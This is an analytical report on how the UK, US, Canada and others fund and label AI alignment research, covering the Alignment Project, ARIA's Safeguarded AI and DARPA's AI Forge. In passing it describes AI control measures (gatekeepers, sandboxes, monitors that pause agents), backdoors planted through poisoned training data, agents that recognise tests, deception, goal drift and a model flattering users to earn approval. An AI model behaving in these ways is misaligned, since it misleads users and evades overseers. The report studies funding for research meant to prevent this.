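These statements are compatible. The guidance allowed funders to do their own scoring, but they may not have done so. It also dates from July 2025, when OpenAI was not a member. Full proposals were due by 15 October and the institute planned to decide in November, so the review had probably finished before OpenAI's grant became public in February. That supports the company's account. But OpenAI was describing its own conduct as a donor, and neither it nor UK AISI said in their announcements which projects its money paid for.

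A donor can also change which projects are funded without choosing any of them. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at an average of £450,000 each. If the panel had already ranked the proposals, the money would have funded the next 12 or so on the list. Those teams would otherwise have received nothing from this fund, so the grant would have been additional in the ordinary sense. To check this, an outsider would need the ranking and the date the panel completed it.

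The permission to score applications was more relevant to Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which were in the coalition from the start and so could have used it throughout the review. Whether they did is unclear from UK AISI's account of the selection. OpenAI also had an indirect connection from the start through Zico Kolter, an expert adviser whom Transformer described as a member of the company's board. But the advisers had no formal role in choosing projects.

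### The second round that did not open

When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer, and DSIT said the same. In March, UK AISI still had a notice on the project's website that it expected applications to reopen then.

By 13 August the notice had changed. The UK government now said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", and gave no reason. It added that UK AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes, and it referred readers to the institute's general grants page.

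This affected more people than the first round had helped. UK AISI had told the more than 700 unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again in later rounds. Researchers who first heard about the project when the February awards were in the news have never had a chance to apply.

Despite the notice, a second round could still take place in 2027, and the institute may still be paying for alignment research. If a future academic programme funded the same work as "AI security", for example, the apparent fall in alignment funding would partly reflect a change of name.

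### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project left UK AISI in 2026 to start a non-profit called Resolution, originally named Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team. Other founders came from Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how models learn. The interviewer on a podcast by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Irving as Resolution's chief scientist.

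Resolution opened in June 2026 and announced its main grant in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Of the $160 million, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

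The base grant alone is worth about £81 million, three times the Alignment Project's total, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's announcement. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took more than five months from its application deadline to its public announcement, but it was considering over 800 proposals rather than one.

Resolution's research plans overlap a lot with the Alignment Project's agenda. Both include scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, and both emphasise mathematical reasons for confidence in a system's behaviour. They differ mainly in who does the research. The Alignment Project paid outside teams that had applied through an open call, whereas Resolution will spend most of its money on its own staff, with a small budget for grants to others. An economist with a university job could apply to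 the Alignment Project without leaving her post. Resolution might fund her too, but it had not announced an open call for outside proposals when it announced the grant.

These departures may have contributed to the lack of a second round. Resolution opened in June, the government's notice had changed by August, and a team that loses its leaders may struggle to run another competition. But the government's notice did not mention staffing, and neither Resolution's launch post nor its grant announcement mentioned the second round. Resolution's founders said they wanted to bring theorists and engineers together in one large organisation, use AI to speed up the research, and remain free to raise the alarm if they found that alignment was harder than AI companies assumed. A tight budget or a change of priorities at the institute could also have ended plans for a second round.

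## Is ARIA's Safeguarded AI an alignment programme?

Safeguarded AI came close to being an alignment programme when ARIA launched it in 2024, but it is much less of one now. It originally aimed to produce AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour. Since 2026 it has mainly aimed to use AI to prove that other things are safe, starting with security software. Its £59 million budget is more than twice the Alignment Project's total, so any estimate of British alignment funding depends heavily on whether it includes Safeguarded AI.

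### How the original design worked

Dalrymple started from a weakness in how developers test AI. They try a model on a finite list of questions, and even if nothing goes wrong, they know little about the questions they left out. He wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe result would stay below a fixed limit for every starting condition in an infinite set, such as all the plausible states of an electricity grid on a winter evening.

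The electricity grid was one of ARIA's own examples. An AI controller might decide from minute to minute how much each power station and battery supplies. To make that safe, engineers would first build a mathematical model of the grid that included factors such as demand, weather and equipment failures. AI would help by extracting data and equations from measurements and scientific papers, and people would review every change before accepting it. The grid model would also have to allow for events that nobody can put a probability on, such as a fault in a new type of battery.

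The engineers would then write a safety specification. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. If the rule covered one day of operation, a controller exactly at the limit would cause such harm about once every 27 years. But if a grid controller did nothing, the whole country might black out, and the rule would not count any harm the controller caused to people whom that blackout would have harmed. A better comparison might be what today's human operators would have done.

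Next, developers would train the controller, and a separate AI model would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every situation the grid model allows. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard, so a small, simple program could check this one, and nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. If the proof failed in some situations, developers could use those situations as extra training examples.

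ARIA called the whole system of checks a gatekeeper because the controller could run only after passing them. In one version, the gatekeeper would also check each action in advance. For example, before the controller drained the batteries to meet the evening peak, the gatekeeper would calculate whether a simpler backup controller could very probably still stabilise the grid afterwards. If not, or if the check took too long, the backup would take over.

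In a revised version of his thesis, Dalrymple loosened the standard of proof to allow methods whose estimates become correct only in the limit as computation grows, provided they included adversarial training (practice on deliberately difficult cases). So even before ARIA changed the programme's direction, a "guarantee" could be weaker than a mathematical proof.

### Three technical areas and £59 million

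ARIA divided the original programme into three technical areas, and Dalrymple designed each to answer a particular doubt about the whole idea:

- Scaffolding covered the modelling language, the proof checker, the software for human reviewers and ways for the public to help set acceptable risks. The doubt was that nobody can write down mathematically what "safe" means in the real world.
- Machine learning covered the AI models that would help write the grid model, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass the checks. The doubt was that such controllers could not compete with ordinary ones.
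- Applications covered trials in real industries. The doubt was that no one would use the result.

ARIA planned to give its largest award, £18 million or about 30% of the budget, to a single British non-profit organisation for work on machine learning. Frontier models (the most capable of their time) would stay inside a secure facility, where researchers would use them to make "narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety". The public would get these applications, such as a grid controller, but not the general-purpose models used to build them.

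This arrangement would reduce the danger from advanced AI only if most developers adopted it, and Dalrymple used a simple game to show when they might. Two developers each choose between mainstream AI and safe designs. He assumed a 50% chance of a disastrous accident with mainstream AI, as a neutral starting point rather than an estimate, and a 0.6% chance with safe designs. On a scale where an accident is worth 0 and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1, the expected payoffs after a successful programme were:

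| | Rival chooses safe designs | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer chooses safe designs | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If each developer expects the other to use safe designs, neither gains by abandoning them, but a developer who adopts them alone does badly. Dalrymple therefore wanted the programme to produce an international scientific consensus that gatekeepers were practical, as well as a working demonstration.

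### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA opened the competition for the £18 million in June 2025 and cancelled it shortly before the 1 October deadline. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the intended abilities without the grant, and that ARIA would more likely than not have turned down every applicant.

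ARIA then dropped the main competition for applications, which would have paid a few teams to build full demonstrations in fields such as energy. Teams with early-stage awards could finish their projects. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

ARIA gave another reason for this decision. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan made most sense if developers might keep high-risk models off the open market. ARIA had hoped they would, but concluded that this hope had proved false.

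Sometime between the November 2025 interview and May 2026, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann replaced him as programme director. She had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside him. Dalrymple had already agreed to cancel the machine learning award and had proposed a mathematically verified firewall as the next demonstration, so the new direction was not simply her preference.

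In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go to tools instead. She also wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient. The only remaining technical areas are tooling and applications. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software, models and proofs that a trusted program can check. A controller with a monitor and a backup is still on Ammann's list of possible applications, but cybersecurity comes first.

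ARIA opened a £20 million call for verified cybersecurity on 20 May 2026. It plans to pay three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and to pay an independent team to attack what they build. One suggested target is the part of an SSH server that handles connections from unknown users on the internet. SSH is the standard way to log in to a server remotely.

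AI is central to this work because proofs about software have taken a great deal of labour. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA wants to find out how much faster people can do this with AI, and it warned that proposals that don't make AI central are unlikely to succeed. On its latest funding page, ARIA says it will name the first successful teams in the coming months.

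### How the two theses use "alignment"

Neither director describes Safeguarded AI as an alignment programme in their thesis. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple uses "align" in the ordinary sense when he says the machine learning organisation should enter partnerships only if they "align with the mission". In the appendix on the game between two developers, he calls the outcome without an accident "Aligned", which is close to the technical sense. The word's only other appearance is in the web address of a paper on the Alignment Forum.

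Ammann's 2026 thesis uses "aligned" or "alignment" three times. One use concerns whether human institutions stay "broadly aligned" with people's interests. The other two are technical and appear in her list of open questions. She writes that AI agents can help with proofs without being trusted blindly, but that how much they help still depends on how aligned they are, so her team will monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves.

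Ammann treats alignment as something the programme partly relies on but others have to supply. The thesis that explicitly mentions alignment research therefore proposes less of it than the other thesis does, so a keyword count would show the change in the wrong direction.

### Label, problem and methods

Whether Safeguarded AI counts as alignment funding depends on whether an analyst classifies it by its label, the problem it addresses or its methods.

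ARIA has never labelled Safeguarded AI an alignment programme. In 2024 it presented the programme as AI safety, promising "a new era for AI safety" in *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. ARIA has since moved the programme from a wider area of work called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, which doesn't have "AI" in its name. None of the programme's 22 theory projects has "alignment" in its title, though six have "safe", "safety" or "safeguarded".

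The problem a programme addresses is a better guide, and by that standard the 2024 programme counts as alignment. A grid controller that provably does what people specified, and doesn't cause blackouts, reliably pursues what they intend within one narrow job. A national blackout would also threaten collective security. The secure facility for frontier models was closer to AI control, because it was meant to be safe even if nobody could trust the models inside. UK AISI's Alignment Project accepted both alignment and control research.

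LawZero's Scientist AI, one of the Alignment Project's winners, closely resembles the gatekeeper. Both rely on a separate checker, although Scientist AI's is a trained model rather than a small proof-checking program. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, was also listed as scientific director in the Safeguarded AI programme team that ARIA expected to support the machine learning work. It would be odd to count Scientist AI as alignment research and exclude the 2024 gatekeeper because of its name.

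The 2026 thesis addresses a different problem. Ammann begins with the fact that AI agents can write software much faster than anyone can check it, and the call for proposals begins with attackers who use AI to find flaws. A verified SSH server keeps out criminals, foreign spies and misaligned AI systems alike, but it does not make any AI system more likely to do what people intend.

Methods are the least useful of the three tests. The programme has always relied on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, and on branches of mathematics such as category theory, which studies how structures fit together. These techniques can apply to an AI controller, a firewall or a model of an epidemic. UK AISI also welcomed proofs in its agenda, so an unusual method doesn't rule a project out. But the cancelled award was for training AI systems to behave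 in provable ways, and without it the programme's methods have moved further from ordinary alignment research.

| Test | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | No: AI safety | No: verification and resilience |
| Problem | Yes, as a mixture of alignment and control | Only in part |
| Methods | Partly: proofs, and training AI to satisfy them | Weakly: proofs, mostly about other things |

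The projects varied from the start in how closely they related to alignment. Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" and Alessandro Abate's project on certifying AI agents are easy to connect to it. "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets" (Petri nets are diagrams of processes that run in parallel) is much harder to connect, and makes sense as alignment funding only if it is treated as one component of the gatekeeper. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the Petri net project and Abate's as active and Kosoy's as closed. Kosoy's project may have closed because it finished, so its status does not show that ARIA has turned against alignment.

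### Would a guarantee make an AI system aligned?

The argument for counting the 2024 programme as alignment depends on its guarantees ensuring that systems do what people intend, but a proof shows only that a system meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, like the "do nothing" comparison for a grid, the system can pass every check and still act against people's intentions. A critic could therefore say that ARIA funded the easier half of alignment, making systems follow rules, and left out the harder half, writing rules that capture what people want.

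ARIA did fund some work on that harder half. Part of the scaffolding budget was for teams of social scientists to work out how the people affected by a system could agree on its specification and on acceptable risks. Dalrymple also looked for applications where scientists already understand the system well. It is much easier to say what a power grid should do than what a general-purpose assistant should do. This answers the objection well for narrow systems, and Dalrymple planned to use advanced AI only to build such systems.

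A proof also depends on the mathematical model of the world. If the grid model omits a type of failure, the guarantee doesn't cover it. To address this, Dalrymple proposed comparing incoming data with the model while the system was running, so that operators would notice when the two diverged. That would catch some errors, though perhaps not in time. This objection is a weaker reason to reclassify the programme, because research can be about alignment even if it doesn't work, but it would matter more to someone deciding whether to fund the programme.

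The narrowness of the guarantee is a more serious problem for classifying the programme as alignment. A proof about a grid controller gives no assurance about a chatbot. In 2024 Dalrymple could answer that developers should keep their general models contained and release only systems that had passed a gatekeeper. Developers have little reason to do that without an international consensus, and Ammann no longer expects that consensus in time. The 2026 programme could still produce a safe grid controller, but it has lost most of its connection to the behaviour of AI in general.

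Some of the work is still connected to alignment. Ammann's plans for tooling include scalable oversight, which for her means helping a small group of people follow and direct the work of many AI agents. This is related to the problem that appears most often in UK AISI's agenda. The call for proposals also invites work on the systems that run AI models. Stronger barriers in those systems could help contain a misaligned model, although ARIA mainly discusses theft, tampering and leaks.

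The tools might also improve training. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that AI companies could reward models for writing code with a valid proof, which is much harder to fake than code that passes a few tests. Checking proofs could avoid the problem OpenAI had with thumbs-up clicks, which a model can earn by flattering users. The benefit would probably be limited to tasks with a precise specification, which rules out tasks such as giving good advice.

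One way to classify borderline projects is by what the finished proof is about. A project belongs with alignment or control if the proof is about how an AI system behaves, but it is security research if the proof is about an SSH server, even if an AI system wrote the proof. Checking a program written by an untrusted AI falls between the two, because the proof limits the harm the AI can do through that program. By this standard, most of the 2024 plan is alignment or control research, but most of the £20 million cybersecurity call is not.

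UK AISI might have been more generous, because it gave applicants a broad answer about software security. ARIA's call is mainly a response to attacks by AI, so a team building a verified SSH server could have cited that answer to argue that its work was in scope for the Alignment Project. The team would have found it harder to show that its work addressed the project's two research questions.

### What the £59 million does to the total

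The Alignment Project's total is about £27 million. Adding all of Safeguarded AI brings this to £86 million, more than three times as much. Leaving out the cybersecurity call reduces the sum to £66 million, assuming the call's £20 million comes from the programme's existing budget. This is likely, since ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million. The £18 million that ARIA moved into tools is also part of the £59 million, so adding it would count it twice.

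Even £86 million is an upper limit, because ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers and may have paid its contribution from Safeguarded AI's budget. If it did, adding the two totals counts that money twice. Correcting the figure would require knowing how much ARIA gave and which budget it used.

The effect is larger for public money alone. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's funds, so governments and public agencies provided at most £21.4 million. Adding £59 million would make that almost four times as large, before any correction for double counting. A minister could therefore claim, without awarding any new grants, that Britain had nearly quadrupled its public funding for alignment.

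It would be more informative to give Safeguarded AI its own line, and to separate the awards ARIA made under the 2024 thesis from those it made after it changed direction. The earlier awards were mostly for parts of a system meant to keep advanced AI within agreed limits. To classify the later ones, an analyst would have to look at what each team is trying to prove.

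## What does the US government call this research when it funds it?

The US government mostly calls alignment research "AI interpretability", "AI control" and "adversarial robustness". The White House used those terms in its July 2025 Action Plan, and in 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, built a programme called AI Forge around them. Under "control", DARPA invites research that the UK's Alignment Project would call alignment. No AI Forge award had come to light by December 2026, so much less is known about what the US has funded than about what it is willing to fund.

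### What the White House recommended

The Action Plan argues for this research mostly on the grounds of usefulness. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, quotes its statement that engineers often cannot explain why a large language model gave a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use in defence and in "other applications where lives are at stake". Military commanders have good reason not to rely on a model if they cannot tell when it will fail, whether or not they worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

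The White House recommended a technology programme led by DARPA, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which tests AI models. It also recommended including the subject in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, as IAPS, a think tank, noted in its response. Finally, it proposed hackathons, which Breaking Defense describes as open invitations to outside experts.

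None of this came with money. Congress decides in appropriations acts what federal agencies can spend, so an agency that wants to act on a recommendation has to use money it already has or ask Congress for more.

The strategic plan would not provide funding either. The White House assigned its Office of Science and Technology Policy to produce the plan "to guide Federal AI research investments." As of December 2026, there is no known published version, and no known appropriation specifically for interpretability, control and robustness.

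NSF's first response, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, was more general and promised new AI Research Institutes for foundational AI and for uses in fields such as health and education. Some of these institutes may study how to make models reliable, but counting their whole cost as alignment funding would be a mistake.

### "Alignment" in White House documents

None of the Action Plan's 30 section headings names alignment as a research field, and the recommendation for a DARPA programme does not mention it. The word does appear in a section on free speech, where the White House asked US CAISI to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

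This sense is easily confused with the technical one. If a Chinese company trains a chatbot to avoid certain subjects and it does, the chatbot is aligned with the company in the technical sense, because it does what the company intended. But the proposed evaluation would measure the politics of the chatbot's answers, which would not help anyone make AI systems do what their developers want.

In the same section, the White House proposed that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This is also a demand about how models behave, but the White House did not call it alignment, so an analyst searching for that word would find the test for Chinese models but not this proposal.

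US CAISI doesn't use "alignment", or any other form of "align", in its list of tasks. The list appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the centre's new name, and includes evaluating foreign models for "malign foreign influence". The centre says its evaluations of national security risks will focus on demonstrable ones, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons.

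The White House has since used "alignment" in its technical sense in another document, a safety accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". The signatories also wanted to make sure the technology "behaves as intended", which is close to a definition of alignment.

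The accord is voluntary and does not fund research (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord makes it less likely that the administration avoids the word on principle. The companies may have suggested the word, since they use it in their own work, and attitudes may also have changed in the 14 months after the Action Plan.

### AI Forge's timetable and budget

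DARPA took about ten months to turn the recommendation into a programme. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies met and agreed on a list of research problems. On 1 June, DARPA asked universities for information, with a deadline of 22 June. It envisaged projects lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* web page, which gives no total budget.

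DARPA and its partners limited each first-round project to $1.5 million over 12 months, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. Applicants estimated their computing needs separately, so a project could be worth more than the cap. AI Forge would need to fund about 24 projects at the full $1.5 million to match the Alignment Project's £27 million, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's donation to that project.

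In late August 2026 GovSignals listed no active projects and no published results. By October the programme had an agenda for a second round. DARPA may have chosen winners without announcing them, because universities still have to negotiate contracts after they are selected.

The projects could also be harder to find because Riverside Research, which handles applications for DARPA, will negotiate a subcontract with each winning university. An analyst who searched only NSF's grants might miss them, even though NSF helped design the programme.

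### Who can apply

The rules on applicants are much stricter than the Alignment Project's. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, so LawZero, one of the Alignment Project's winners, could not have led an application. The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident, though foreign researchers can join in other roles with approval. National laboratories cannot take part.

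Each university can submit only one proposal per round, on one problem. If no others joined the 129 participating institutions, GovSignals would have expected at most 129 eligible proposals, while the Alignment Project received more than 800. Stanford, which leads three of the five Alignment Project awards described earlier, was not among the 129.

Because of the limit, universities do part of the selection themselves. If one Berkeley professor wants to study how models acquire the wrong goals and another wants to protect models from hackers, the university has to choose between them before DARPA sees either proposal. When DARPA asked for information, a senior administrator also had to authorise each response, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. An administrator who did not know that DARPA's "control" included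 alignment could easily have steered the university towards cybersecurity.

After universities apply, the programme's governing council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. At the end of the 12 months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

### What DARPA means by its three terms

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for the first round, divides 15 problems equally between interpretability, control and robustness.

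DARPA uses "interpretability" to mean making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people, which is broader than studying what goes on inside a model. One of the problems is explaining failures without seeing the model's internals. For example, an AI agent managing military supplies might order fuel correctly for three weeks and then send a shipment to the wrong base. Investigators would have only its messages and actions to work out which earlier event led to the mistake, and would then have to test their explanation.

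Where researchers can see inside the model, DARPA wants them to find causes rather than correlations. Part of a model might be active whenever the model recommends a retreat without causing that recommendation. Researchers could switch that part off and see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, they would have better grounds for predicting what the model would do under pressure.

DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is nearly the usual definition of alignment. DARPA's term also covers AI control in the usual sense.

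The first control problem is clearly about alignment. DARPA blames many failures on goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people want, as with OpenAI's thumbs-up clicks. DARPA also mentions goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in a new situation. For example, a drone trained to land on a marked pad that is always beside a hangar may learn to look for hangars instead, and later land beside one that has no pad.

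As a remedy, DARPA suggests work on training methods and on models that recognise their own uncertainty. A model should stop and ask a person when the stakes are high and it is unsure. Applicants must also provide tests showing that the model follows its operator's intentions.

Two other control problems arise because something may still go wrong. One is building secure sandboxes, which limit what an agent can do and what information it can pass on. DARPA's stated reasons for distrusting agents include "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". The other problem is that checking every action in advance could make an agent too slow to use. DARPA therefore suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest later.

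The other is to intervene while an agent is working. If a monitor detects a supply agent leaving its assigned task, the operator's software might change the agent's instructions, take away one of its tools or pause it. This is hard to do quickly, with incomplete information, and without stopping the whole mission whenever the monitor makes a mistake.

The remaining control problems are about evidence. Researchers would trace where a system's components came from and what changed between versions. They would develop tests that predict how agents behave in real use, even if the agents can tell they are being tested. DARPA asks for tests of deception and goal drift. Both DARPA and UK AISI ask for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

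Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. An attacker might add a few harmful files to the training data so that a model behaves normally until it sees a secret signal, or take over one agent in a group and use it to deceive the others. Research on the second kind of attack partly meets a request from IAPS researcher Joe O'Brien, who wanted the government to add research on how multiple agents interact. But DARPA's interest here is in sabotage, and groups of agents can also fail without an outside attacker.

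### How the terms match the UK's two questions

Most of AI Forge's agenda relates to at least one of the Alignment Project's two research questions, but the three American labels divide the work differently.

| AI Forge subject | Stopping dangerous actions (UK "AI Control") | Designing systems that would not attempt them (UK "AI Alignment") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Partly: tracing why an agent acted | Partly: finding the cause in training |
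| Control: steerable models | Partly: stopping to ask for help | Yes |
| Control: sandboxes and intervention | Yes | No |
| Control: tracing components and predictive tests | Partly: evidence before use | Partly: tests for deception and goal drift |
| Adversarial robustness | Partly: isolating a compromised agent | Mostly no, except for hidden behaviour learned from poisoned data |

DARPA's AI Forge overlaps most broadly with the UK agenda on scalable oversight, the Alignment Project's most frequent problem. AI Forge's first agenda mentioned it under interpretability, in a problem about evaluating scientific results from systems that know more than human experts. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* reports that by October a very similar problem had moved to a new fourth area called "AI Assurance".

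Britain uses the label "alignment" for much the same problem that the US first called "interpretability" and then, less than five months later, "assurance". An analyst tracking spending by area would record a fall in interpretability and a rise in assurance, even if the same team continued the same experiment.

### Does the US fund alignment under other names?

AI Forge's rules are good evidence that the US government is willing to fund alignment research under another name. DARPA's definition of control, its interest in how models learn the wrong goals and its concern about internal misalignment all fit the technical sense of alignment. A researcher could relabel a suitable proposal for the Alignment Project's design question as "verifiable steerability" and fit AI Forge's scope without changing the science.

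In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the programme's promoters also present it as a way to get "alignment research" into use in government. I would give this less weight than DARPA's definitions, because the promoters were recruiting on LessWrong and had a reason to use its readers' vocabulary.

DARPA has also pursued similar aims under other names. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes DARPA's AI Forward initiative, which focused on "trustworthiness" and technology that operates reliably. An earlier campaign, AI Next, spent more than $2 billion on AI for national security. That money covered AI techniques in general, so counting all of it as alignment funding would be misleading.

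Only one of the 15 problems in AI Forge's first agenda is mainly about designing models that pursue the right goals, while ten are about interpretability or control in DARPA's sense. If DARPA spread $36 million equally across all 15, an analyst could report anything from $2.4 million to $24 million as alignment funding, depending on how strictly she defined alignment. The real budget is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how much the definition matters.

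A more basic objection is that DARPA is interested in obedience rather than alignment. A drone that reliably attacks whatever its operator selects is aligned to the operator, but that would not reassure someone who thinks alignment should also protect other people. This is a serious disagreement about whose intentions count, but the technical problem may be the same. A training method that stops a military drone from learning the wrong goal could also help prevent this in a hospital robot.

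DARPA argues that the problems it wants solved are underfunded because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for some military needs, such as stopping an agent from moving secrets between classification levels. It is less convincing for goal misspecification, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop ChatGPT from flattering its users. Some of the control research might therefore have happened without DARPA, though perhaps later or without publication. AI Forge teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which would make it useful to others even if a company had already done similar work privately.

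### What the missing word might leave out

In their usual research senses, none of the Action Plan's three terms necessarily covers how to train a model to have the right goals. DARPA could easily have left out this part of the alignment problem if it had used those senses, but it included it by defining control broadly.

The category therefore depends on the people who write each agenda. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months. The second one has nine problems instead of 15, and according to GovSignals, the control area now covers whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents". It includes enforcing limits, checking that agents remain steerable when objectives change, and controlling AI systems that do research on their own. Steerability is still included, but the headings emphasize authority over agents more than how agents acquire their goals.

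The larger gap is probably in methods. A complexity theorist could spend several years on UK AISI's question about whether honest debate needs an impractical amount of computation, and might end up proving that the method cannot work. AI Forge projects are expected to have something to demonstrate after 12 months, which suits software and experiments better. A theorist could still win money for a small, well-defined result, and DARPA does ask for secure designs with proofs. But the deadline would discourage the more uncertain mathematical projects, whatever the programme was called.

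Its national security purpose also affects which questions are eligible. A study of whether an AI assistant tells an intelligence analyst what she wants to hear would be much easier to justify than a study of whether ChatGPT flatters lonely users, although the two could use many of the same methods. Their results might differ, though, because the analyst has colleagues, training and other sources to check, and the lonely user may have none of these.

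Adding "alignment" to the title might help researchers recognise that their work is eligible, and it would make the programme easier for outsiders to count. But foreign universities would still be ineligible, and the short timetable, the military purpose and the limit of one proposal per university probably exclude more alignment research than the current title does.

### A new name for AI itself

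In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order, which applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law". US CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

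The centre may also be getting new managers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says the news site The Information reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report partly to Michael Kratsios, whose office is responsible for the missing strategic plan. This would presumably make it easier for him to make the plan consistent with AI Forge, if he wanted to.

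On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office, one of AI Forge's sponsors, the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes will continue, and describes Marine Corps guidance that "SI" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI.

AI Forge's second agenda still uses "AI Control" and the other old names, but later federal calls may refer to "SI control", which a search for "AI control" would miss. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that are better than people at every cognitive task, and some study how to align such systems. An analyst who searches federal documents for "superintelligence" to find that research may now also get unrelated results, such as a Navy request for ideas on arranging equipment inside a submarine.

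## Do other governments fund alignment under that name?

Canada and China have both listed alignment as a research topic in their own funding calls, and China did so 18 months before Britain launched the Alignment Project. Australia backs the Alignment Project, and the European Union funds a doctoral network whose organisers put "alignment" in its name. The largest award in this comparison is up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, but the recipient did not mention alignment when announcing it.

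### Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, the day Britain announced the Alignment Project, the Government of Canada (2025) issued a news release with "AI alignment research" in its title. The government promised the project C$1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian CAISI), to be paid through the research organisation CIFAR. That was about £550,000 at the exchange rate implied by the release, or 2% of the project's later total funding of £27 million.

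The government described alignment as making advanced AI "operate in a reliable and beneficial way, without unintended or harmful actions". Six days later Davidson, writing for CIFAR, defined it as developing AI in a way "consistent with human interests and values". CIFAR's wording leaves more room for research on fairness. For example, a chatbot that understands one dialect better than another may behave as its developers expected, but many people would say it conflicts with their values. Applicants had to meet UK AISI's criteria, so the difference in wording probably had little effect on who won.

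CIFAR reserved the money for Canadian research and spent it on four projects. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures that are too rare to find with ordinary testing. If a chatbot gave dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. Jiang plans to estimate how likely such failures are with standard statistical tools for rare events, which researchers seldom use on language models.

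Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, wants to know whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release, or whether developers need a more fundamental safeguard. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents.

Yonatan Kahn's project looks the least like alignment. Kahn, also at Toronto, will generate simulated data from high-energy physics. Because researchers will know the true quantities behind the data, they can check whether a model has learned them or only found a shortcut. This fits under learning theory in UK AISI's agenda, but someone who saw only the title would probably classify it as physics. Of the four titles, only Kong's contains the word "alignment".

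The four projects together cost C$660,000 in their first year. Funding them all for a second year at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR could extend only two of them within the original pledge.

Adding these sums could count Canada's C$1 million twice. The money is part of the Alignment Project's total and probably also part of CIFAR's AI safety budget, since CIFAR includes the four projects in its national programme.

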